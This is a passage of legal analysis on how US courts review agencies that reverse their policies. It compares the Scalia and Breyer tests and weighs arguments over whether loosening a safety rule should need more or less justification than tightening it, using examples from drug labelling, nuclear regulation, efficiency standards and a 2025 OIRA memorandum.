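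Kennedy thought that whether a change needs a fuller explanation depends on the case. Sometimes science or technology has advanced since an agency adopted a policy, and the agency has years of data to draw on. In other cases, the new circumstances are so unfamiliar that the agency must guess, as it did the first time. Kennedy would ask in each case whether the agency's reasons for the change, given its data and experience, show that the new policy rests on rational and neutral principles.

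Kennedy then found that the FCC had done enough by explaining that it now read *Pacifica* differently, though he admitted that this was not a model for agency explanations. Breyer read the same few sentences and found no explanation at all. The two justices agreed on what an agency must explain but disagreed about whether the FCC had explained it.

Murphy (2010), in *Politics and Policy Change in American Administrative Law*, concludes that *Fox* produced two majorities of five, one behind Scalia and a different one behind Breyer. This is fair as a count of opinions. Five justices held that an agency need not prove its new reasons better than its old ones, and five wrote or joined opinions saying that it must explain why it dropped the old ones. Dorf goes too far when he writes that Scalia's view of policy change did not win five votes, since Kennedy joined the section of Scalia's opinion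 that sets out the standard.

The two groups do not have equal authority, though. Scalia wrote the opinion of the Court, which lower courts must follow, while Breyer's five votes combine a dissent with a concurrence. They also disagree less than they appear to. Breyer never asked for proof that the new reasons were better, and Scalia required an explanation when an agency contradicts its own findings. They still disagree about old reasons that were neither findings of fact nor something people had relied on. Kennedy's agreement with Breyer seems to cover such reasons, but he explained his principle mostly in terms of findings of fact.

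### One rule change under both tests

Suppose an agency capped workers' exposure to the solvent at 10 parts per million and gave two reasons. It had found that exposure at 20 parts per million damages some workers' livers. It also wanted a wide margin of safety because most of these workers are in small workshops and seldom see a doctor, so nobody would catch the damage early. The agency now raises the cap to 20, and nobody has relied heavily on the old one. Whether the change passes each test depends on what the agency writes.

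| The agency's explanation | Scalia's test | Breyer's test |
|---|---|---|
| Does not mention that there was a lower cap | Fails | Fails |
| Says 20 is harmless and ignores its earlier finding | Fails | Fails |
| Says 20 is harmless and shows what was wrong with the earlier studies | Passes | Passes |
| Accepts that 20 does some harm, says a lower cap costs too much, and ignores the point about doctors | Probably passes | Probably fails |
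| Says the same, but adds that it has considered the point about doctors and now gives more weight to cost | Passes | Probably passes |

The tests differ only in the fourth row, and the agency could remove that difference by adding one sentence. This is why Murphy called Breyer's solution formalistic and easy to evade. A competent agency lawyer can list the old reasons and write after each that the agency now weighs it differently.

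Even the fourth row is uncertain. Under *State Farm* an agency fails if it entirely overlooks an important aspect of the problem, and a court applying Scalia's test might count the workers' lack of medical care as one. Breyer criticized the FCC on this ground. In effect, he would treat a major reason for the old policy as important because the agency once treated it that way. Under Scalia's test, challengers would first have to persuade the court that the matter was important.

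Lawyers noticed early on that the gap might be small. In a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (*Holy F-Word, Batman*), Jonathan Adler wanted agencies to explain a change as well as the new policy, but did not think this would necessarily add much to their burden. Dan Farber, whom he quoted, thought the ruling might not differ starkly from the lower courts' existing practice, especially given Kennedy's opinion. Farber still expected it to help agencies at the margins, and both men thought it would help the Obama administration reverse Bush-era policies. Breyer was more worried, because he believed that the appeals courts had always asked agencies to explain their changes and that the majority's rule could significantly alter that practice.

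The extra sentence still has some value. In the fifth row, the agency has to admit publicly that these workers still seldom see a doctor and that it has decided to accept the risk. Workers, unions and members of Congress can then attack that judgment directly. If the workers now got free annual check-ups, the agency would have a much better reason to give, and answering Breyer's question would lead it to find out. The protection is uneven, because an agency that gave several careful reasons for a rule leaves its successors much more to answer than one that gave a single vague reason.

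Murphy first proposed keeping Scalia's simpler test but having judges apply it in a suspicious "mood", an idea he took from an opinion by Justice Frankfurter. That would fit the disagreement between Kennedy and Breyer over how much to forgive in a thin explanation. Murphy later moved closer to Breyer. In *Unfoxing Judicial Review of Agency Policy Reversals* (2020), he argues that agencies should have to give expert answers to the question "Why change?". He contends that Scalia's approach assumes pressure from elected politicians can make an agency's change of policy legitimate, and that this expects more of elections than they can deliver.

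### The test after *Wages and White Lion*

The Court returned to the subject in 2025, in a case about e-cigarettes. Under a 2009 statute, companies need authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell new tobacco products. The FDA rejected two companies' applications to sell flavoured liquids for e-cigarettes. The companies complained that the agency had judged their applications by different criteria from those it had earlier given in guidance documents. The Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit agreed and called this a "regulatory switcheroo", as Howe recounts in *Court tosses out lower-court ruling against FDA in flavored vape dispute*.

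All nine justices voted on April 2, 2025, to set aside the Fifth Circuit's ruling, as recorded in SCOTUSblog's *Food and Drug Administration v. Wages and White Lion Investments, LLC* (2025). Justice Alito wrote the opinion. The Fifth Circuit had been too eager to treat vague and heavily qualified guidance as a definite position, according to the National Law Review's summary. The FDA had not really changed its position except on the companies' marketing plans, which it had failed to consider. The Court sent the case back for the Fifth Circuit to decide, under the correct standard, whether that error was harmless.

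Wildermuth (2026), in *The Brave New World of Administrative Law*, says the decision named a new doctrine for agencies that reverse course, the change-in-position doctrine. A court first decides whether the agency has changed an existing policy. If it has, the court applies Scalia's test, which the decision repeats in places word for word. That test requires the agency to take account of serious reliance on the old policy, a requirement Alito read narrowly. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Upholds FDA's Denial Of Marketing Authorization For Flavored E-Cigarettes* (2025) points out that a company's belief about how an agency will use its enforcement discretion does not count as serious reliance.

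Kennedy has also had some influence on the present test. In *Encino Motorcars v. Navarro* (2016), he wrote for the Court that agencies may change their policies if they provide a reasoned explanation for the change, and Alito repeated that formula. Explaining the change sounds like more than explaining the new policy, and a court that wanted to ask Breyer's question could start from those words. But the Court has not adopted Breyer's requirement that an agency revisit the considerations behind its old policy whenever those considerations mattered to the agency.

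The first step may matter more than the wording of the second. An agency that qualifies everything it publishes may never have a position to change, so it would owe no explanation under either justice's test. Safety rules that went through notice and comment are usually definite enough to avoid this problem, but informal guidance often isn't.

The Court could have said more in June 2026 in *FCC v. AT&T*, a dispute over fines against wireless carriers. Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court upholds FCC's ability to penalize AT&T and Verizon* reports that several justices had questioned the FCC at oral argument about its apparent retreat from an earlier position that its fines were binding. But the Court ruled 8–1 for the FCC on a different question, whether the agency's procedure violated the constitutional right to a jury trial, as Farah (2026) explains in *Justices steer clear of energy enforcement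 in FCC fight*. The supplement that Hickman, Pierce and Walker published that summer still had *Wages and White Lion* as its latest case on arbitrary-and-capricious review.

Lower courts can still require a lot from agencies under this test. Early that month, a federal district court in Washington ruled against the government for abandoning settled tax guidance on clean energy credits with minimal explanation. Taxpayers had arranged projects, loans and contracts around the guidance. Bloomberg Tax's *Week in Insights* (2026) concludes that an agency in this position must acknowledge that reliance, explain the change, and fit its remedy to a clearly stated problem. An agency that has to identify the problem with its old policy has largely answered Breyer's question.

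## The view that loosening protection needs more justification than tightening it

Breyer's question, "Why did you change?", sets the same standard for tightening a rule as for loosening it. Other judges and scholars have thought that an agency owes the public more justification when it removes protection. The Supreme Court declined to make this the standard of review in *State Farm*, but the lower court in that case had come close to doing so, and several areas of law already treat loosening differently from tightening.

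### The D.C. Circuit on the airbag repeal

In *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co. v. Department of Transportation* (1982), a year before the Supreme Court ruled, a D.C. Circuit panel heard the insurers' challenge to NHTSA's repeal of the passive-restraint requirement. Judge Abner Mikva, who wrote the opinion, thought no court had yet settled how closely to review a rescission. A repeal looks somewhat like a refusal to regulate, which judges seldom overturn because the agency may have more pressing uses for its resources. But the D.C. Circuit had also called sharp reversals "danger signals".

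Mikva noticed that those warnings came largely from cases about licences and individual disputes, where an agency that abandons its precedents may treat someone unfairly. It was less obvious why judges should worry about an agency reversing a general rule, since legislatures do this all the time. He answered that "an agency is not a legislature". Congress gives an agency power for a purpose, and an abrupt change may mean the agency is ignoring that purpose. So he tried to work out how far the repeal had strayed from what Congress wanted.

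He relied on three episodes. In 1974 the House voted to stop the department from ever requiring passive restraints, but the final law allowed it to require them unless both houses vetoed the requirement. In 1977 the department submitted its new requirement and neither house vetoed it; the Senate voted 65 to 31 to shelve a resolution of disapproval. In 1980 negotiators from both houses proposed keeping the requirement and making the five biggest-selling carmakers offer airbags on some models. The House voted 209 to 192 in favour, but the sponsors had chosen a procedure that required a two-thirds majority, and the proposal never became law.

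Mikva concluded that Congress had come as close to endorsing the requirement as it could without enacting it. He wrote that an agency needs "increasingly clear and convincing reasons" the further it departs from the direction Congress has indicated.

On this sliding scale, scrutiny becomes stricter the further an agency departs from what Congress wanted. Whether the agency was loosening or tightening a rule mattered only because Mikva thought Congress had favoured more protection. He said he would review the repeal as searchingly as his court had reviewed the requirement's adoption in 1977, which had itself reversed Secretary Coleman's decision of a few months earlier. If Congress had spent the 1970s trying to get rid of passive restraints, the same test would have meant stricter scrutiny for an agency that imposed them.

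Mikva's treatment of uncertainty gave the existing protection more support. NHTSA had said it couldn't reliably predict a large enough rise in belt use. He thought this reversed the question, because an agency repealing a rule it once expected to save lives should have some evidence or argument that the rule will fail. If NHTSA was unsure, it could have run surveys, tested prototypes, or suspended or amended the requirement. He added that an agency couldn't adopt a rule merely because it doubted that the status quo was any better, so his burden of proof favoured whatever was already in place.

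### Why the Supreme Court rejected the sliding scale

The Supreme Court agreed that the repeal was arbitrary but called this part of Mikva's analysis misguided. Even State Farm, which had won with it, conceded that events in Congress after the 1966 Act did not raise the standard of review. The Court said it had never let later congressional action raise or lower that standard. Even if Congress had clearly ratified the requirement without writing it into the statute, the Court reasoned, that would not show what Congress thought about a later repeal.

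They also read the three episodes differently. In their view, Congress hardly showed support for the rule by reserving the power to veto it. Congress may have left the veto unused because it trusted the agency's expertise, and members who liked the rule in 1977 might have changed their minds by 1981. The 1980 bill never passed, and other events suggested opposition to the rule. In December 1979, for instance, the House voted 320 to 73 to deny NHTSA money to enforce any requirement that did not let buyers choose ordinary belts.

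The Court was right about this, because votes on failed bills are poor evidence of what Congress wants, and a judge who can choose among them can usually find some that seem to support a given reading. But the justices still relied partly on the safety mandate in the 1966 Act itself when they faulted NHTSA for ignoring airbags. Later arguments for asymmetry rest mostly on enacted purposes like this one.

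### Fidelity to a protective statute

Merrick Garland, later a D.C. Circuit judge and Attorney General, was one of State Farm's lawyers. In 1985 he published an article called "Deregulation and Judicial Review". According to its abstract, which appears in Notice & Comment's *Merrick Garland, Aspiring Administrative Law Professor?*, judges were putting more emphasis on keeping agencies faithful to the purposes of Congress and had largely stopped treating them as small legislatures whose job was to balance competing groups. Vester, in *Turning Square Corners* (2025), quotes Garland's observation that courts reviewing deregulation were especially concerned to protect the people a statute was meant to benefit.

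The case for asymmetry rests on the agency's mandate. Suppose Congress tells an agency to protect workers from toxic solvents. An agency that lowers the exposure cap is doing what Congress asked, and has to show that the lower cap helps and that its cost is reasonable. An agency that raises the cap has to reconcile its decision with the instruction to protect workers. Shapiro (2019), in *Rulemaking Inaction and the Failure of Administrative Law*, writes that a protective mandate is "not neutral between action and inaction". He wants courts to enforce a minimum on what an agency does as well as a maximum.

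Garland's argument supports stricter scrutiny of loosening only where the statute favors protection. After Congress began deregulating the airlines in 1978, an agency that brought back fare controls would have been unfaithful to the statute. Most safety statutes are protective, so fidelity to them will usually count against loosening, but few have only one purpose. The 1966 Act required car-safety standards to be practicable and to meet the need for safety, so an agency that drops a costly, ineffective standard can claim to be faithful to both requirements.

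Shapiro also thinks that judges already treat repeal with more scepticism than the uniform standard implies. An agency that revokes a rule has to overcome the evidence it collected when it adopted the rule, which is hard unless the agency was wrong then or circumstances have changed. Judges scrutinize amendments less, because they accept that more than one version of a rule can be reasonable. They defer most when an agency never writes a rule. In the Reagan years, the federal workplace-safety agency issued no new health standards for five years.

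If Shapiro is right, an agency that wants to help solvent manufacturers should raise the cap from 10 parts per million to 20 and leave the rest of the rule alone. Workers might lose most of their protection, but the agency would avoid the scepticism that judges reserve for outright repeal. A court that wanted to scrutinise loosening more strictly than tightening would have to look at how much protection people lose, whether the agency amends the rule or repeals it.

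### Beneficiaries who are many and poorly organised

The other argument from the 1980s concerns who takes part when an agency reconsiders a rule. Vester uses the term "regulatory beneficiaries" for people who gain from rules imposed on others, such as patients in a regulated hospital. There are usually many of them, each with a modest stake, and some don't know the rule exists. A factory owner, however, knows what the ventilation a rule requires costs and can pay a lawyer to object. By the late 1960s, many judges and scholars believed that industries had captured the agencies meant to regulate them.

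Procedure adds to the imbalance. A company can challenge a rule when the agency enforces it against the company. The people a rule protects never face enforcement, so they can only challenge the agency's action as a whole, and they may struggle to show that they have a right to sue. Companies also often talk to agencies before a proposal is published, when the main choices are still open.

Vester finds that the D.C. Circuit responded by reviewing agencies closely when they withdrew protections, and more leniently when a change hurt the companies they regulated. In *Public Citizen v. Steed* (1984), NHTSA had suspended a programme under which manufacturers graded the treadwear of their own tyres. The manufacturers graded inconsistently, and NHTSA said it didn't want to mislead buyers. Mikva, writing for the court again, found that the agency had worked out a way to repair the grading method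 but never proposed it. He held that the agency should have considered this repair before suspending the programme, although nobody had suggested it in the public comments. Few agencies that tighten a rule have to explain why they didn't use an alternative they had drafted.

Cass Sunstein, a law professor, wrote about *State Farm* in "Deregulation and the Hard-Look Doctrine" (1983). In a 1985 article that Vester quotes, he described courts as making sure that an agency has deliberated about public values and hasn't merely given in to a dominant faction. This is a reason to scrutinize any agency under pressure from a powerful group, whether it is tightening or loosening a rule. In a panel discussion with Pierce, Elliott and colleagues, Sunstein called *State Farm* "basically right" and objected to the Supreme Court's sharp distinction between action and inaction in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985).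 He wanted courts to take the people a rule protects as seriously as the companies it restricts. His position is closer to Walters's symmetry than to a heavier burden on loosening.

The argument that the people a rule protects are poorly organised also fits its most famous case badly. State Farm was one of the country's largest insurers, with expensive lawyers and an obvious interest in fewer injuries. NHTSA estimated that much wider belt use would eventually save $4.3 billion a year in insurance premiums. Drivers might have lost without such an ally, and many beneficiaries have none, but a judge can't assume that nobody powerful opposes a change just because it loosens a rule.

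In *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020), the Supreme Court gave beneficiaries some of this protection without mentioning any difference between loosening and tightening a rule. The first Trump administration had ended a programme that protected people from deportation if they had been brought to the United States as children. Chief Justice Roberts faulted the department for ignoring narrower alternatives and for not considering who had relied on the programme, including participants' families, employers and communities. Vester says the Court had never before required an agency to acknowledge reliance by such indirect beneficiaries.

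He welcomes the decision but accepts that agencies can't answer every reliance claim from everyone a rule affects. Other scholars think judges already use the decision to obstruct elected governments. States have invoked *Regents* against the Biden administration's reversals of stricter Trump-era immigration policies, so its beneficiaries include people who want tougher enforcement as well as people who want protection from it. The ruling helps anyone with settled expectations, so it will help the people a safety rule protects only if they had come to depend on the rule.

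### How a drug label changes in each direction

In several fields, lawmakers and regulators have written rules that make protections harder to loosen than to tighten. Prescription drug labels are the clearest example. The FDA approves a drug's label along with the drug, and section 314.70 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations governs later changes. A manufacturer with new evidence of a risk can add or strengthen a warning and start distributing the new label as soon as the FDA receives notice. The manufacturer needs the FDA's approval before it can weaken or delete a warning.

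Suppose a company sells an arthritis drug whose label mentions occasional liver damage. Doctors then report a dozen cases of liver failure, and the company finds reasonable evidence that the drug caused them. It can file a stronger warning with the FDA and ship the new label the same week. The FDA reviews the change afterwards and can order the company to stop if it disagrees. Two years later, a large trial finds no more liver failure among patients taking the drug than among those taking a placebo. This evidence is much better than the original reports, but the company must submit it and keep the stronger warning until the FDA agrees to change it.

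It makes sense for the FDA to treat weakening a warning more strictly than strengthening one, because the company profits from a milder label. Strengthening a warning goes against the company's short-term interest, which gives the FDA some reason to trust the company for a while. The FDA has no such reason when the company wants to remove a warning that hurts sales.

A company can strengthen a drug's warnings without prior approval only if new evidence points to a risk that is different from, or more serious or frequent than, what it had already reported to the FDA. The evidence must also support a causal link to the drug. Changes to the summary at the top of a modern label, which includes any boxed warning, generally need prior approval whether they strengthen or weaken the warnings. Generic manufacturers must match the brand-name label, so they can't add a warning on their own.

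A drug maker that is allowed to strengthen a warning before the FDA approves the change can be liable for failing to do so. *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) concerned a musician who lost her forearm after a clinic injected her with Wyeth's anti-nausea drug. Wyeth argued that it couldn't be liable under state law for a label that the FDA had approved. The Supreme Court disagreed, because Wyeth could have strengthened the warning without waiting for permission.

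Removing a warning can take years, as it did for Chantix, Pfizer's drug for quitting smoking. In 2009 the FDA required a boxed warning about serious psychiatric effects. By 2014 Pfizer thought its studies justified removing the box, but the agency's advisers recommended waiting for a large trial. That trial, with more than 8,000 smokers, found no significant increase in such effects compared with a placebo or a nicotine patch, and the FDA removed the box in December 2016. In the meantime, some smokers had probably avoided a useful drug. Strengthening a warning doesn't always make patients safer, although the labelling rule has to treat it as if it does.

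### Nuclear operators and their own plans

Similar rules apply to documents that American nuclear plant operators write themselves. Each operator has a quality-assurance programme for ensuring that parts and work meet safety requirements, and an emergency plan for a release of radiation. In 2025, section 50.54 of title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations let operators revise both but restricted revisions that weakened them.

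An operator could change its quality-assurance programme without approval as long as it did not reduce the commitments that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had accepted. To reduce one, it had to identify the change, give its reason, and explain why the revised programme would still meet the Commission's criteria. It could go ahead once the Commission's staff agreed, or after 60 days if they hadn't responded.

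The emergency plan had a stricter version of this rule. The operator had to analyse each change and keep the analysis. If a change did not make the plan less effective, the operator could make the change and report it within 30 days. If it reduced the operator's ability to carry out an emergency function, the operator had to apply for a licence amendment and wait for consent. It could not assume consent, however long it waited for a reply.

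An operator might want to replace two on-site radiation specialists with one specialist and a contractor an hour away. Even if it describes the change as a reorganisation, it must first analyse whether the plant could still measure a release in time. Inspectors can then check the analysis, even when the operator concludes that it needs no permission. But the operator is the first to judge whether the change weakens protection, so a mistaken or self-serving analysis may let a weaker plan take effect before anyone outside the plant has looked at it.

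### Rules against backsliding

Congress has sometimes forbidden loosening outright. Since 1987, federal law has barred the Department of Energy from amending an appliance standard to allow higher energy use or lower efficiency. The department can tighten a standard if the new one is technologically feasible and economically justified.

In its last days, the Clinton administration finished a rule raising the minimum efficiency rating of central air conditioners from 10 to 13. The Federal Register published it on January 22, 2001, two days after Clinton left office. The Bush administration delayed the rule and replaced the 13 with a 12. In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Abraham* (2004), the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit held that the ban on weakening efficiency standards applied from the day the Department of Energy published the higher standard, before any manufacturer had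 to meet it. The department therefore could not lower the standard to 12, however good its reasons were.

Officials can also loosen a standard without changing its numerical limit, by redefining what it covers. Federal law limits a showerhead to 2.5 gallons of water a minute. In 2020 the Department of Energy decided to count each nozzle on a fixture as a separate showerhead, so a fixture with three nozzles could use 7.5 gallons a minute. The Biden administration restored the older definition in 2021, and President Trump ordered its repeal in 2025.

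Water law is more flexible. Under the Clean Water Act, a factory or sewage plant that discharges into a river needs a permit with pollution limits, and since 1987 the Act has generally prohibited a renewed permit from having weaker limits than the old one. The regulator may relax a limit if the plant has changed substantially, if new information would have justified a weaker limit at the start, if the regulator made a technical or legal mistake, or if the plant installed and properly ran the required equipment but still couldn't comply. Even then, the new limit must not violate the river's water-quality standard. When the Environmental Protection Agency revises a drinking-water rule, it must keep at least the existing level of health protection.

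The exceptions for permits resemble Breyer's test, but they rule out most of the reasons a regulator could give under it. A regulator can say that the facts have changed or that it made a mistake, but not that it now gives more weight to the factory's costs.

Under international human-rights law, governments may reduce protection of economic and social rights if they can justify doing so. Countries that join the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights promise to use the maximum of their available resources to achieve rights such as health care, education and social security over time. In General Comment No. 3 (1990), the UN committee that monitors the treaty wrote that deliberate backward steps need the most careful consideration and must be "fully justified" in light of all the treaty's rights and the country's available resources. Its 2000 comment on health care put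 the burden of proof on the government and required it to have considered every alternative. The comments aren't binding, and the United States has signed the treaty but never ratified it.

| What changes | More protection | Less protection |
|---|---|---|
| Warning on a drug label | Maker can usually act at once and notify the FDA | Maker needs approval first |
| Nuclear quality-assurance programme | Operator can act and report | Operator needs approval, or 60 days without a response |
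| Nuclear emergency plan | Operator can act and report | Operator needs approval first |
| Appliance efficiency standard | Allowed if feasible and economically justified | Forbidden |
| Water-pollution permit | Allowed | Forbidden unless an exception applies |
| Social rights under the UN treaty | Expected as resources allow | Government must fully justify it |

Only the UN committee asks for a stronger justification. The FDA and the nuclear regulator mainly change who decides and when, so the company that would benefit from a weaker document can't approve it alone. An operator with ordinary reasons may still get permission.

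### Whether courts may do what lawmakers have done

The main objection to this view is that the American rules in the table come from lawmakers, or from agencies using power lawmakers gave them, not from judges reviewing an agency's reasons. If arbitrary-and-capricious review already put a special burden on loosening, Congress would have had less need to write anti-backsliding clauses. The car-safety statute also expressly put repeal under the same review as adoption.

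The Supreme Court had already told judges not to add to the law in this way when it held in *Vermont Yankee* (1978) that courts may not impose procedures on agencies beyond those the law requires. Another reason for caution is that if judges may invent a preference for protection, later judges may invent the opposite preference. Sunstein and Vermeule (2015) argue in *Libertarian Administrative Law* that the D.C. Circuit, which once favoured environmental and consumer interests, had begun to favour regulated companies, again without a proper basis in the Administrative Procedure Act.

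Some recent critics want less judicial review of agencies' reasons in general. *Some Doubts About the Duty of Reasoned Decision-Making* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) urges the Supreme Court to reconsider the close review of policy changes that is associated with *State Farm*.

Supporters of stricter scrutiny for loosening can reply that Congress also enacted a safety statute's protective purpose, so a judge enforces the statute by making an agency reconcile a weaker solvent limit with an instruction to protect workers. This reply justifies asking how a repeal serves the law's purpose, as the Supreme Court did in *State Farm*, but not demanding stronger reasons for every loosening. Congress can pass a protective law and still let the agency decide how much protection is worth its cost.

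The objection therefore succeeds against a general rule made by judges, but it is much weaker when legislators, regulators or companies design their own rules for revision. The FDA and the nuclear regulator chose to restrict weakening where a private company keeps a safety document and would often save money by relaxing it. A body in a similar position could do the same without a court's permission.

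Courts may still have one way to enforce a minimum level of protection without a special test for loosening rules. Bolinder (2026) argues that judges should be more lenient about agencies' discretionary choices but stricter about whether agencies are acting lawfully. In 2024, the Supreme Court stopped requiring judges to defer to agencies' reasonable readings of unclear statutes, so judges now generally have to decide for themselves what a statute means. If the best reading of a workplace statute requires some minimum protection from solvents, a repeal that leaves workers with less is unlawful, however carefully the agency explains it.

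## The view that loosening should be easier than tightening

Some lawyers and officials think an agency should need less justification to loosen a rule than to tighten one. They point out that a cap on workers' exposure to a solvent, for example, costs factory owners money for as long as it stays in force, whereas lifting the cap doesn't require anyone to do anything.

### Regulation as the exception

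DeLong, a Washington lawyer, made the fullest early case for this view in *Repealing Rules*, shortly before the Supreme Court decided *State Farm* in 1983. He pointed out that markets, the common law, voluntary standards and collective bargaining already govern most of American life. He called these the "default drive" and thought the government should regulate only where they fall short. An agency that repeals a rule returns the decision to these systems. Without an airbag rule, for instance, drivers might still ask for airbags if insurers offered a large enough discount.

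DeLong inferred that an agency must be able to justify a rule for as long as it keeps it. If it would not adopt the rule today, given what it now knows, it should repeal it. Repeal would then take much less work, because most rules depend on a series of claims that must all be true. Suppose an agency capped the solvent because it damages livers, factories use a lot of it, and ventilation is affordable. If factories have since switched to something else, the agency could repeal the cap without reopening the liver studies. DeLong would still have required the agency to consider people who had relied on the rule, and he would not have let it repeal a rule merely because powerful people disliked it.

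The solvent example supports this view because the cap no longer serves a purpose. In the airbag case, an assumption behind the rule also failed, since carmakers no longer planned to install many airbags, but NHTSA could have fixed the problem by requiring them. A failed assumption is a good reason to reopen a rule, but the agency still has to consider whether a small amendment would fix the rule.

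DeLong also worried that judges might make an agency prove that the market would do better than the rule. A main argument for markets is that governments are bad at predicting which outcome will be best, so judges would be asking for knowledge that the agency thinks nobody has. But DeLong's own examples suggest that the ordinary test doesn't demand this. He thought the FCC succeeded in defending its deregulation partly because it carefully explained how market forces would work. Another agency lost its case, and he thought it had been "a bit cavalier" in assuming that the market would take care of smoking on aeroplanes.

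Law & Liberty's *The State Farm Case and the Promotion of Deregulation* adds two policy reasons for this view. The first is that deregulation removes coercion that regulation imposes on people. The second is that agencies tend to regulate too much, partly because regulation generally benefits them. The essay calls *State Farm* a lost opportunity for deregulation and proposes that Congress could still give repeals a lighter procedure or more lenient review.

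The point about coercion is serious, but it leaves out the solvent worker, who may have no practical way to avoid the fumes once the cap is gone. The essay doesn't provide the evidence its claim about agencies' incentives needs. Some of the evidence suggests the opposite, including the study Walters cites on how often agencies leave their power to regulate unused.

### The carmakers' comparison with doing nothing

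In *State Farm*, the Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association argued that courts should review a repeal as they review a refusal to make a rule, which it believed meant a much narrower test than arbitrary-and-capricious review. The comparison has some force because factory workers end up with the same legal protection whether an agency never caps a solvent or lifts an existing cap. Judges rarely second-guess an agency that declines to make a rule, so the association could ask why they should be stricter when an agency repeals one.

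The Supreme Court based its answer mainly on the 1966 car-safety law, which made repeal subject to the same review as adoption. The carmakers' reading would have made the right to challenge a repeal in court meaningless. The justices also rejected the idea that changing circumstances naturally favour repeal, since such changes may equally call for revising or extending a rule.

The Department of Transportation defended the repeal on a different ground, accepting arbitrary-and-capricious review but suggesting that it requires only the minimal rationality that the Constitution requires of a statute. The Court rejected this comparison because the presumption that a law passed by Congress is constitutional differs from the presumption that an agency has properly carried out a law.

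The two solvent agencies differ in what they know. The one that never acted may have no findings about the solvent, while the one that lifts its cap once concluded that workers needed the cap. It is reasonable to ask the second agency why it no longer acts on that conclusion, even though the workers' legal position is the same in both cases.

The Court also left agencies a quicker way to relieve companies by loosening a rule temporarily, which takes less explanation than a full repeal. When the department argued that it was sparing carmakers the cost of complying with an ineffective measure, the justices replied that NHTSA could have suspended or delayed the requirement while it studied an airbag mandate.

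### Rehnquist and the change of president

Justice Rehnquist's partial dissent offers a democratic argument for easier repeal. Writing for four justices, he found NHTSA's explanation on detachable belts "by no means a model" but adequate. The agency admitted that the belts would probably increase seat belt use somewhat, but decided that the increase was not enough to justify the cost. It also promised more public education and said it would consider regulating again if carmakers did not make the technology available.

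Rehnquist then wrote that NHTSA's new view seemed to be related to the election of a president from another party. He reasoned that officials in one administration may worry more about public resistance and uncertainty than their predecessors did, and that voters who change the administration give an agency "a perfectly reasonable basis" for reappraising its rules. But he added that the agency must stay within the bounds Congress has set, and that a new administration may not refuse to enforce laws it dislikes or ignore statutory standards.

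Rehnquist's dissent supports making rules easier to change in either direction. A president who campaigned on stricter car safety could use the same argument to restore the requirement, and Rehnquist joined the passage in which the Court refused to apply different standards of review to loosening and tightening. The dissent helps the case for easier loosening only when voters have just chosen a president who wants to loosen.

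An election can explain why an agency now gives more weight to cost, but it isn't evidence of whether people will leave a detachable seat belt fastened. Rehnquist wrote of a "reappraisal", and an agency that reappraises a rule still has to report what it found. In December 2025, a federal court in Massachusetts set aside a pause on federal approvals for wind energy because the agencies' only explanation was that the president had ordered it, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program.

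### Memorandum M-25-36

In October 2025 the White House built a preference for loosening rules into its procedures. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the White House budget office, reviews agencies' significant rules before they publish them. Its acting head, Jeffrey Bossert Clark Sr., wrote a memorandum on speeding up deregulation. The Regulatory Review's *Speeding Up the Deregulatory Process* introduces the memorandum and replies from three experts.

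OIRA normally has up to 90 days to review a rule. Clark set a presumptive limit of 28 days for deregulatory actions that rest on a factual record, and 14 days for repeals of "facially unlawful" rules. He also told agencies to presume that loosening a rule does not trigger certain duties that presidents imposed by executive order, such as consulting states and tribes or checking whether a rule takes private property. He argued that presidents wrote those orders with new regulation in mind. That is fair for the property check but less convincing for consultation, because a state may have to deal with pollution that a federal rule used to prevent.

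Clark complained that agencies were not making full use of the president's instruction to repeal facially unlawful rules without public comment. He counted a rule as facially unlawful if the agency can see that it is unlawful after reading the rule, the statute and other law, including ten recent Supreme Court decisions, even if no court has struck it down. He reasoned that asking for comments is unnecessary because no comment could make an unlawful rule lawful, and that delay only keeps the rule in force. An agency that also wants to defend the repeal on policy grounds would usually have to take comments.

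The reasoning is sound for a plainly unlawful rule. But Clark told agencies to go ahead when they are convinced of their position and it has "a reasonably good chance of success" in court. Such a position may still lose, and then the agency will have repealed a lawful rule without hearing from anyone who would have defended it.

Clark conceded that "at a high level of abstraction" courts apply the same arbitrary-and-capricious standard to repeals that rest on facts as they do to regulation. But he thought deregulation differs from regulation in four ways that agencies should weigh. Daniel Farber, a law professor at Berkeley, answered him in *The Case Against Rollback Exceptionalism*, published in The Regulatory Review.

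| Claimed feature | Clark's argument | Farber's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Liberty | Deregulation leaves people and firms freer to pursue their own interests | Rules protect freedom too, such as that of people with asthma whom pollution keeps indoors |
| Combined effects | Repeals reinforce one another, as when cheaper energy helps technology firms and then consumers | Tariffs and immigration limits must then spread harm in the same way, which the administration ignores |
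| Past uncertainty | Agencies adopt rules on predictions, and experience may show that the costs exceed the benefits | None |
| Likeness to non-enforcement | Repeal in effect makes a policy of not enforcing permanent, and courts tend to respect enforcement choices | Non-enforcement shifts scarce resources for a while, but repeal changes the law for good |

Farber is right that liberty counts on both sides, so it can't justify a general preference for loosening. It may still matter in particular cases, especially where a rule restricts people mainly for their own protection. An adult who doesn't want to pay for an automatic seatbelt has a better complaint than a factory owner who doesn't want to ventilate a workshop. Farber's reply on combined effects is mostly a charge of inconsistency. A stronger objection is that protections can also reinforce one another, as when cleaner air keeps people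 well enough to work.

Past uncertainty is the best of Clark's four points. An agency knows more about a rule after ten years than it did at the start, and it should use what it has learned. But experience can also show that a rule was right. In July 1980, fifteen months before the repeal, NHTSA reported that experience with thousands of cars on the road had confirmed its estimates, and that automatic protection in every car would save about 9,000 more lives a year. Experience is therefore a reason to re-examine old rules without presuming the result.

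Clark added to his fourth point that an agency whose records show few violations can argue that the rule was never needed. But the number of violations is a poor test of whether a safety rule is needed. If every factory obeys the solvent cap, inspectors will find no violations, even though the cap may be the only thing keeping workers safe.

Farber also accused Clark of contradicting himself by arguing both that agencies have no choice about repealing unlawful rules and that repeal resembles a highly discretionary enforcement decision. The charge is weaker than it looks, because Clark made the first argument about rules an agency considers unlawful and the second about lawful rules it wants to repeal on factual grounds.

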